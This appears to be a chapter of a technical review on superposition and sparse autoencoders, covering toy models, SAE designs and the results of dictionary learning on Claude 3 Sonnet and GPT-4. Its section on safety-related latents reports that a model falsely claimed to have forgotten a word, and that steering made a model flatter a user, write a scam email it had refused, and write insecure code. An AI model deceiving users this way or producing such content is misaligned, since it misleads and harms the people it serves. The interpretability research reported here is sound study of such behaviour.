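### Fractions of a dimension

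To study larger cases, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured the share of a dimension that each feature receives. If $u_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one, this share is

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^2}{\|W_i\|^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} (u_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator adds to that amount the extent to which other features use the same direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension each score 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

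One might expect the scores to change smoothly as the features become sparser. Instead, they clustered at particular fractions, which correspond to regular arrangements of points:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

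The network fills its 30 dimensions with many such groups, each perpendicular to the others, so features in different groups don't interfere. Several of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem, which asks how electrons that repel one another would arrange themselves on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly specific to their toy model, in which all the features were equally common, equally important and independent.

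Features of real text and images are not independent, so the experiments with correlated features may be more relevant. When features tended to occur together, the networks gave them perpendicular directions if there was room. When features rarely occurred together, the networks tended to give them interfering directions, preferably opposite ones. If real networks behave similarly, features that share a neuron should often be ones that rarely appear together, which fits the case of cars and dogs.

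Besides causing ordinary errors, interference may make networks easier to attack, because an attacker can change one feature's output by making small changes to many others. The researchers found that the networks' vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, but they were hesitant to say how far this explains the similar weakness of real networks.

### Computing with features in superposition

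So far, the toy network has only stored and recovered features. Its compressed layer has no ReLU, so the individual coordinates there, like those in the residual stream, have no special meaning. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to that layer and trained the network to compute the absolute value of each input. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, since $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. With 40 neurons, it handles 20 features.

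The network received 100 features. When these were often present, each neuron represented one feature. When they were sparse enough, the network used polysemantic neurons to compute approximate absolute values for more features than it could with one feature per neuron. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features usually remained monosemantic, while others became polysemantic.

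Many of the mixed neurons had one feature with a large weight and several with small weights. Such a neuron looks monosemantic to anyone who examines only its strongest activations, which is a reason for caution about studies that do so, like that of Geva and colleagues.

In some cases, Elhage and colleagues could see how the network limited the damage from sharing a neuron. One neuron might read feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −½, then write to output A with a weight of ½ and to output B with a weight of 2. Both features come out at the right size. Feature B hardly disturbs output A, but feature A adds four times its own value to output B. A second neuron suppresses output B whenever this would happen, and the final ReLU sets any negative result to zero.

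### The limits of computation

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied the theoretical limits of such computation in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*. In their setup, each feature is either on or off, and a layer must detect every pair of features that are on together. A single neuron can detect one pair by computing $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. With a separate neuron for each pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

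Their alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, and the neuron fires if at least two of them are on. Averaging all the neurons connected to both A and B shows whether both features are on. If they are, all of these neurons fire. If only A is on, a neuron fires only if its subset includes another active feature, which is rare when features are sparse. With this method, the number of neurons needed for $n$ features grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the inputs are themselves in superposition. Errors build up over many layers, so deeper networks need extra layers to correct them and a width that grows as about $n^{2/3}$.

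Hänni and colleagues also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all these pairs detectable. A probe may therefore detect a combination of features that the model never uses.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, showed that for a broad class of tasks, $m$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ features. This limit exists because the weights have to encode what to compute. A layer with $m$ neurons has about $m^2$ weights, and specifying which two of $n$ features to combine takes a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. They also constructed networks that come close to this limit. Doubling the number of neurons therefore roughly quadruples the number of features a layer can compute, whereas it squares the number it can store.

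Adler and Shavit's limit applies to networks that can be set up to compute any chosen list of combinations. The layer that Hänni and colleagues designed detects about $n^2/2$ pairs with about $\sqrt{n}$ neurons without breaking this limit, because it always detects every pair and so its weights don't have to specify a selection. Being able to compute a chosen list is closer to what a trained model needs.

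It is less clear how often training finds such solutions. Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in small trained networks. A toy model that Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025 seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons, and did better than a network that computed 50 perfectly and ignored the rest. But Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an unintended side effect of the design, which mixed other inputs into each target answer. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

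### Evidence from real models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for superposition in Pythia language models, using probes that could read only a few neurons at a time. If a concept had its own neuron, a probe limited to that neuron should detect it. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the study found many polysemantic neurons, but researchers could recover concepts cleanly from small combinations of them. Hänni and colleagues cite the study's finding that small sets of neurons represented certain two-word phrases, but no single neuron did.

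Superposition would produce this pattern. Suppose three neurons each respond to a particular phrase and to several other things, but only that phrase activates all three. The phrase can then be identified from the three neurons together but not from any one of them. However, a layer with enough neurons to give each feature its own could also spread a feature over three neurons, so this pattern doesn't show that there are more features than dimensions.

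Word vectors are another kind of example. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026), the vector for "tie" combines several more basic directions. The most important of these are close to words for clothing and for competition records.

Words with several meanings also make polysemantic neurons harder to count. A neuron that fires on both neckties and drawn matches may seem to respond to two unrelated concepts when it responds only to the word "tie". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that earlier research overlooked this possibility, and that measures of polysemanticity can therefore wrongly count such neurons as polysemantic.

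The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which researchers should show that they can recover more features from a layer than it has dimensions and that the features' directions overlap. Listing what each neuron responds to doesn't show either of these. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

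### Superposition and scaling laws

The clearest quantitative evidence comes from how models improve with size. As language models get larger, their loss, a measure of prediction error, falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) proposed in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that superposition helps explain this curve.

They used a version of the toy model from Elhage and colleagues, with some features more common than others, and changed the training procedure to control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the network represented only the most common features. Its loss came mainly from the features it left out, so the way the loss changed with width depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the network represented all the features, and the loss came from their overlaps. In a network of width $m$, the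 dot product of two nearly perpendicular directions is about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so its square is about $1/m$. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss, and it roughly did across a wide range of feature frequencies.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with up to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the unembedding matrix as its direction. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as $1/m$. They fitted the models' loss with

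$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0,$$

where $L_0$ covers the part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, such as the unpredictability of text itself. The best fit for $\alpha$ was 0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04, close to the toy model's prediction of 1.

This is good evidence of superposition in the unembedding matrix, but some overlap there is unavoidable. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and at most 1,600 dimensions, so the tokens' directions can't all be perpendicular. The result doesn't show that MLP neurons are polysemantic for the same reason. The wider models in these families also tend to have more layers. Liu and colleagues argued that the loss due to limited depth should follow a similar curve, but did not test this separately.

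### Polysemanticity by accident

The superposition hypothesis attributes polysemantic neurons to a shortage of dimensions. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) develops this idea by treating each dimension as a limited resource that training divides among features, but acknowledges that polysemanticity has other causes. Lecomte and colleagues proposed that it can also arise without a shortage, and they call this incidental polysemanticity.

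One study examined small networks with at least as many neurons as features, so that every feature could have its own neuron. Before training, the weights are random, so each feature is slightly better aligned with some neurons than with others. Training tends to strengthen these initial advantages. If the same neuron has an early advantage for two features, it can end up representing both. A training penalty that favours sparse activations, or noise added during training, can keep both features on that neuron.

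Such coincidences are common even when there are many more neurons than features. If 100 features are each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs will share a neuron. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the results establish this mechanism in simplified settings, and Lecomte and colleagues also observed it in trained models.

What researchers can do about a neuron that responds to unrelated things depends on the cause. If features share the neuron by accident, a different starting point or training method might separate them without making the model worse, but if they share it because the model has more features than neurons, separating them does make the model worse. In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition by penalising hidden activations, but the loss went up. They expected a large increase in language models, which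 probably have many sparse features. The alternative is to leave the model as it is and look for the directions of its features after training, as sparse autoencoders do.

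## How does a sparse autoencoder separate mixed features?

Before turning to sparse autoencoders, researchers at Anthropic tried to prevent superposition by training models whose neurons rarely fired together. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) report that the neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could fire at a time.

Bricken and colleagues used a small example to explain why training can give one neuron several meanings. A model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and reads text with four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in one context, the model predicts that token with certainty but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or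 about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues decided to train their language model in the ordinary way and separate its features afterwards with a second network.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary, which stays the same for every input:

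$$x \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a direction of length one, $f_i$ is how much of that direction this activation contains, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trace learning a dictionary from unlabelled data to a 1996 proposal by Olshausen and Field that became influential in image processing.

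The encoder computes the amounts, which are the activations of the SAE's latents:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector from them:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions. Training adjusts the weights and biases of both parts to minimise

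$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. They penalise the sum of the activations instead, because it changes smoothly. The SAE could lower this sum without activating fewer latents by making every $f_i$ tiny and lengthening the directions to compensate. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at one.

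Training an SAE doesn't require labels. The researcher runs the language model on ordinary text, records its activations at one layer and trains the SAE on them. After training, the researcher works out what each latent responds to.

### A worked example in two dimensions

The dictionary normally has more directions than the activation vector has dimensions, because a model with superposition represents more features than it has dimensions. Many different combinations of latents can therefore give the same vector, and the autoencoder needs sparsity to choose between them.

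Suppose a model stores three features in two dimensions as unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −½. Suppose also that the SAE has already found these directions and its encoder uses the same ones, with no biases.

If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 0.8, the activation vector is $0.8\,d_1$. Its dot products with the three feature directions are 0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. The ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the SAE recovers the feature exactly.

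Now suppose that feature 1 is active at 0.8 and feature 2 at 0.6. The vector has only two coordinates, so it can't determine three amounts without further assumptions. For example, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1 would produce the same vector as 0.8, 0.6 and 0, because the three directions add up to zero. The sparsity penalty favours the right answer, whose amounts add up to 1.4 instead of 1.7. But the encoder doesn't find it:

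$$d_1 \cdot x = 0.8 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 0.5, \qquad d_2 \cdot x = 0.6 - \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8) = 0.2, \qquad d_3 \cdot x = -0.7$$

The latents come out as 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is off by $0.3\,d_1 + 0.4\,d_2$, and the squared error is

$$0.3^2 + 0.4^2 - 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.13,$$

which is a quarter of the squared length of $x$. The SAE has identified the right two features but underestimated both, because each one lowers the other's dot product.

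Repeated passes could correct this, each subtracting the current reconstruction from $x$, applying the encoder to the remainder and adding the result to the previous estimate. A second pass gives 0.6 and 0.45, with a squared error of 0.0325. Each further pass cuts the squared error to a quarter of its previous value, and the estimates approach 0.8 and 0.6. Different encoder weights wouldn't achieve this in one step for every pair of features. To measure feature 1 without interference, a latent's encoder direction would have to be perpendicular to both of the other features, which is impossible in two dimensions.

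Bricken and colleagues chose the one-step encoder because it needs little enough compute to train on billions of activations, and because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the language model itself can't access. The model has no iterative solver, and its MLP layers read activations much as the encoder does. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, consider it an open question whether this argument against stronger methods is right.

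Some researchers have since tried to make the encoding more accurate. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe a 2026 method called locally amortized inference, which aims to narrow the gap between a shared encoder and a separate calculation for each input. They caution that closing this gap wouldn't show that the resulting latents are the intended features.

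### Measuring sparsity and accuracy

Researchers measure sparsity by the average number of latents active per token, written L0. The usual measure of accuracy is the variance explained, which compares the SAE's squared error with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\sum \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

A small error can still remove something the model needs. Researchers therefore also run the language model with the reconstruction in place of the original activations and see how much its loss rises. Rajamanoharan and colleagues express the result as the loss recovered,

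$$1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after zero-ablating the same activations.

The percentage of loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is. In one of their tests on layer 20 of Gemma-7B, the model's normal loss was 2.54, zero ablation raised it to 19.59, and a standard SAE raised it to 3.03. The loss recovered is 97%, but the model's perplexity rises by more than 60%. Gao and colleagues suggest measuring how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts text equally well. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by the formula above, but with that reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

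Perfect scores for reconstruction and sparsity wouldn't guarantee meaningful latents. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could have a direction for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation with one active latent per token, but we would learn nothing from it about how the activations are organised.

### The first results on language models

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained SAEs on two small Pythia models, mainly on the residual stream. They used a single weight matrix for the encoder and decoder, as in the example above.

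GPT-4 described a latent from text that activated it strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activations on other text, and the latent's interpretability score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. On average, latents scored higher than single coordinates of the residual stream, random directions and the directions found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage was large in early layers but minimal in the last. Scores were often modest. The first five latents in one dictionary, which were not chosen for interpretability, scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

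The latents also seemed to affect the model's predictions. For example, one latent fired on apostrophes, and ablating it mainly lowered the logit of "s", which often comes next. But the SAEs lost a good deal of information. Replacing the activations in layer 2 of the smaller model with their reconstruction raised its perplexity from 25 to 40.

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model whose MLP block has 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from these neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and most closely examined an SAE with 4,096 latents.

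Adam Jermyn, a co-author of the study, rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn scored each from 0 to 14, based on how specific the interpretation was and how well it fitted both the text that activated the latent or neuron and the words that the latent or neuron made the model more likely to predict. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning Jermyn typically couldn't form any hypothesis about a neuron. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, so this test avoids the weakness of studies that look only at the strongest activations. However, it relied on a single rater from the research team and left out the 460 latents that never or almost never fired.

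One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent and 98% of those that activate it strongly. No single neuron responds to Arabic script in the same way, and the neuron most similar in activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Ablating the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The SAE had no information about the model's output during training, so this is good evidence that the latent captures something the model uses.

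Bricken and colleagues also checked whether an SAE would find similar latents in a model that had learned nothing. They shuffled the model's weights and trained another SAE on its activations. Many of the new latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

The dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues were cautious about these figures because they expected many rare features to account for the unrecovered loss, and not all the latents were interpretable.

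### Shrinkage

The sparsity penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose that a feature has a true strength of 1 and that no other feature is active. The SAE then minimises

$$(1 - f)^2 + \lambda f,$$

and the minimum is at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, the latent's activation is half what it should be, even though a perfect reconstruction is possible. This error is separate from the interference in the worked example, which had no penalty.

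Rajamanoharan and colleagues noted that the encoder has two jobs: detecting which features are present and estimating their strengths. The penalty helps with detection but distorts the estimates. Their gated SAE therefore separates the two:

$$f = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

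The first factor is 1 or 0 and switches each latent on or off, the second sets the latent's strength, and $\odot$ multiplies the two factors latent by latent. The penalty applies only to the gate. An on/off switch provides no useful gradient, so training penalises the positive values inside the gate. Training also requires those values to produce a good reconstruction, so that the gate learns to detect useful features.

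The table compares a standard and a gated SAE on the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B. The standard SAE has 50% more latents, to make up for the extra computation needed to train a gated SAE.

| | Standard SAE | Gated SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 196,608 | 131,072 |
| Active latents per token (L0) | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| Added loss | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Scale of reconstruction (1 = no shrinkage) | 0.88 | 1.00 |

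Correcting the sizes accounts for only a small part of the improvement. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues corrected the shrinkage in a standard SAE but kept its directions, it still performed much worse than the gated version. The penalty had apparently also led the SAE to learn worse directions. Human raters found the gated latents about as interpretable as the standard ones, but the study was too small to show whether they were better.

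### Dead latents

Many latents stop firing during training. With a ReLU, a latent that is inactive on every input receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it tends to stay inactive. The problem is worst in large dictionaries. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it hadn't fired in 10 million tokens, and found that up to 90% were dead without countermeasures.

Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents to match inputs that the SAE reconstructed poorly. Gao and colleagues started training with each latent reading from the same direction it writes to. They also added a loss term that trains the dead latents to reconstruct the error the active ones leave. Only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead.

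### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

Gao and colleagues also removed the sparsity penalty altogether. Their TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero:

$$f = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

The loss is then just the reconstruction error. Researchers can choose L0 directly instead of searching for the right $\lambda$, and no penalty shrinks the activations. Gao and colleagues confirmed this by keeping the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and searching for the activations that gave the best reconstruction. These were higher on average than the original activations in standard SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs. Interference remains, however, and with $k = 2$ and the same encoder, the pair in the worked example still comes out as 0.5 and 0.2.

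TopK uses the same number of latents for every token, although some tokens probably involve more features than others. BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, fixes the total for a batch instead. With an average of 64 latents per token and a batch of 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 64,000 largest activations, wherever they occur. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this rule, so the result for one token doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK. Results were mixed on whether BatchTopK or JumpReLU better preserved the predictions of Gemma-2-2B.

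JumpReLU also lets the number of active latents vary. It passes a value through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and otherwise returns zero:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose interference produces values up to 0.3 in a latent whose feature is absent. A ReLU with a bias of −0.3 sets these values to zero, but also reduces a value of 0.8 from a feature that is present to 0.5. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.3 also sets them to zero, but leaves the 0.8 unchanged. A gated SAE whose two parts use the same directions is mathematically equivalent to one that uses JumpReLU. JumpReLU SAEs learn the thresholds directly.

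A threshold also lets each latent activate independently of the others, whereas in a TopK SAE a latent can be set to zero because another one fired more strongly. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained a TopK SAE on GPT-4o with $k = 64$, then, to remove this dependence, replaced the TopK rule with a single threshold that left 64 latents active on average.

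### Matryoshka SAEs and masking

These designs change how many latents fire and how strongly, but sparsity can also affect what the latents represent. Using one specific latent is sparser than using a general and a specific one together, so a latent for words beginning with S may stop firing on some of those words once a narrower latent covers them. Researchers call this absorption.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, arrange the dictionary in nested sets, like Russian dolls. The smallest set has to reconstruct the activation on its own, which encourages its latents to represent general features. Larger sets can add detail.

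Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, argue that absorption also depends on which words tend to appear together in the training text. They replaced 30% of the tokens at random with "..." before running the language model, and trained Matryoshka SAEs on the resulting activations. At 20 active latents per token, masking raised the SAEs' score for avoiding absorption from 90.8 to 94.6 on Gemma-2-2B and from 86.1 to 88.5 on a small Pythia model, but the Gemma score fell slightly at 80 and 160 active latents. Masking more tokens on Pythia reduced absorption further but made the reconstruction worse.

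### How recovery depends on the assumptions

Researchers can directly check whether an SAE finds the right features only when they already know those features, as with synthetic data. These tests show that an SAE's success depends heavily on choices made before training.

The scale of the inputs affects how well an SAE recovers features. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied SAEs trained on logits, where the unembedding matrix has amplified some directions more than others. If it multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, equal errors in the original activations count 10,000 times as much in the first direction. In one synthetic test, removing this scaling raised the average similarity between learned and true directions from 0.506 to 0.913. When they generated the features in the scaled space instead, removing the scaling made recovery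 worse, so the best scaling depends on how the features arose.

The number of active latents, $k$, also affects how many features an SAE recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a synthetic experiment with 128 features in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with $k = 20$ but only 23.4% with $k = 50$. The same experiment tested Group Bias Adaptation, a 2026 design that adjusts groups of latents to fire at chosen frequencies. It recovered every feature when those frequencies covered the true ones, and 3.9% when they didn't. For a real language model, nobody knows the true frequencies in advance.

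## What did sparse autoencoders find in large models?

At the start of 2024, it was unclear whether SAEs would work on a model large enough for commercial use. Researchers had mostly tried them on small models, and the one Bricken and colleagues studied had a single layer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

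### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

They trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The residual stream also has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer has neurons, so training takes less compute. And if the model builds a feature over several layers, the residual stream adds the pieces together.

The compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of compute, an SAE with more latents must be trained for fewer steps. Templeton and colleagues tried many combinations and recorded the lowest loss they could reach with each amount of compute. This loss fell roughly as a power law as compute increased, and the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these trends to decide how long to train their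 largest SAE.

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Working latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many working latents. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% out of the analysis.

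### What the latents respond to

The best-known latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges and tourist attractions. The researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the latent's description fit the text for about 1,000 activations, from 0 (irrelevant to the text) to 3 (cleanly identifies it). Strong activations matched the description closely, and weak ones less so. The researchers scored three other latents the same way, but had chosen all four because they were easy to interpret.

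These ratings cover only text on which the latent fired, so they can't show whether it fires whenever the bridge comes up. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues tested the latent on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. The same latent had the highest average activation in each language. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

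Another latent responds to errors in code. It fired on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. A third latent responds to functions that add numbers. If one function calls another that adds, the latent fires on both, so it can't be responding only to a plus sign in the function's own code.

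Templeton and colleagues also checked whether they could have found the same features by looking at individual neurons. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier MLP layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. When 100 random latents and 100 random neurons were scored automatically, the latents were rated significantly more interpretable on average.

### Steering with latents

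To steer a model with a latent, researchers clamp the latent's activation, which means holding it at a chosen value $c$. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a way to do this that leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place:

$$x' = x + (c - f_i)\, d_i$$

This changes only how much of the latent's direction $d_i$ the activation contains. Replacing $x$ with an edited reconstruction would also remove whatever the SAE did not capture, which could change the output for unrelated reasons.

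When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest observed activation, the model described itself as the bridge. Clamping the code-error latent at three times its maximum made the model produce an error message for correct code. Clamping it at a large negative value made the model predict the output of a buggy program as if the bug had been fixed. With the addition latent clamped at five times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the output of a function that multiplies 1 by 2.

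The researchers had interpreted these latents from the text that activates them, so the effects of steering on the output are separate evidence for the interpretations. But steering a latent at several times its maximum activation is better evidence of what its direction can do than of what it usually does.

### Intermediate steps in an answer

Ablation gives more direct evidence of how the model normally works, since most latents are at zero most of the time. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which it correctly completed with "Sacramento". They then set each active latent to zero and measured how much the logit of "Sacramento" fell relative to that of "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

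Ablating every latent separately is slow, so they also used a faster estimate, called attribution:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i \;\, d_i \cdot \nabla_x\,(\ell_{\text{Sacramento}} - \ell_{\text{Albany}})$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ measures how the difference between the two logits $\ell$ responds to small changes in the residual stream. Multiplying it by the latent's direction and activation estimates how much the latent contributes. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attributions were also among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active latents. The California latent was only the 97th most active, so someone looking through the strongest activations would probably have missed it.

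If California is an intermediate step in finding the capital, it should matter less for other questions about Bryant. For a prompt asking about his team's biggest rival, the Bryant and Lakers latents again had large effects, but those for California and Los Angeles did not. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they picked a favourable example. On some other prompts, the important latents mostly represented the input or the output, perhaps because the intermediate steps happened before or after the layer they studied.

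### Latents related to safety

The researchers also searched for latents connected to possible harms, and found some for security flaws, deception, power-seeking, flattery and biological weapons. Many of them affected the model's behaviour in the expected way:

- With a latent for insecure code at five times its maximum, the model wrote a program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a mistake that attackers can sometimes exploit.
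- A user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The model normally points out that the saying is old, but with a latent for flattery clamped high, it called the user a genius.
- The model normally refused to write an email asking someone to send the user money, but with a latent for scam emails at ten times its maximum, it wrote one.

In one experiment, researchers asked the model to forget a word. It claimed that it had, although it can't erase text it has already read. A latent for internal conflict was active just before this answer. When the researchers clamped this latent at twice its maximum activation, the model revealed the word and said that it couldn't forget it. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

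Finding a latent for deception doesn't show that a model is deceptive. Any model trained on a wide range of text has to represent betrayal and killer robots, because the text describes them. A latent for AI threatening humanity became active when users asked the model about itself, but the same concept could be used to produce an answer that the model is harmless. Templeton and colleagues described these latents as plausibly useful for safety, but said their work did not show that any of them were useful in practice.

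### Which concepts get a latent

Claude 3 Sonnet can name every borough of London, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. To see what determines whether a concept gets its own latent, they looked at 100 to 200 chemical elements and similar numbers of cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they took the five most active latents, had a model describe them, and asked a person whether any description was specific to that concept.

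Whether a dictionary had a latent for a concept depended closely on how often the concept's name appeared in the training data. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working latents, which is a little less than once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. If the pattern continues, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

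A concept without its own latent may still be present in the reconstruction. For example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Larger dictionaries also use some of their extra latents for finer distinctions. A single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than it took to train the model.

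### Sixteen million latents for GPT-4

A month later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published an SAE for GPT-4 with 16 million latents. They trained it on residual stream activations from 40 billion tokens, taken five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the latents were dead, which left about 15 million working ones, more than Anthropic's dictionary had among its 34 million.

By training many smaller SAEs on GPT-4, they found that the reconstruction error depends on the number of latents $n$ and the number active per token $k$ as follows:

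$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085 \ln k}$$

The error is measured as a share of the variance. Doubling the number of latents in the dictionary reduces the first term by about 11% with 32 active latents and by about 14% with 128. The second term doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. With 32 active latents it is about 0.20, so by this formula even an unlimited dictionary would leave a fifth of the variance unexplained. Gao and colleagues hadn't expected such a limit. They suggested that some of the activations might be unstructured noise, which no dictionary can compress.

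Each doubling of the number of latents required about 1.6 times as much training data. The data can't keep growing more slowly than the number of latents indefinitely, because each latent would eventually have too few examples to learn from. When Gao and colleagues held $k$ fixed, larger language models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error.

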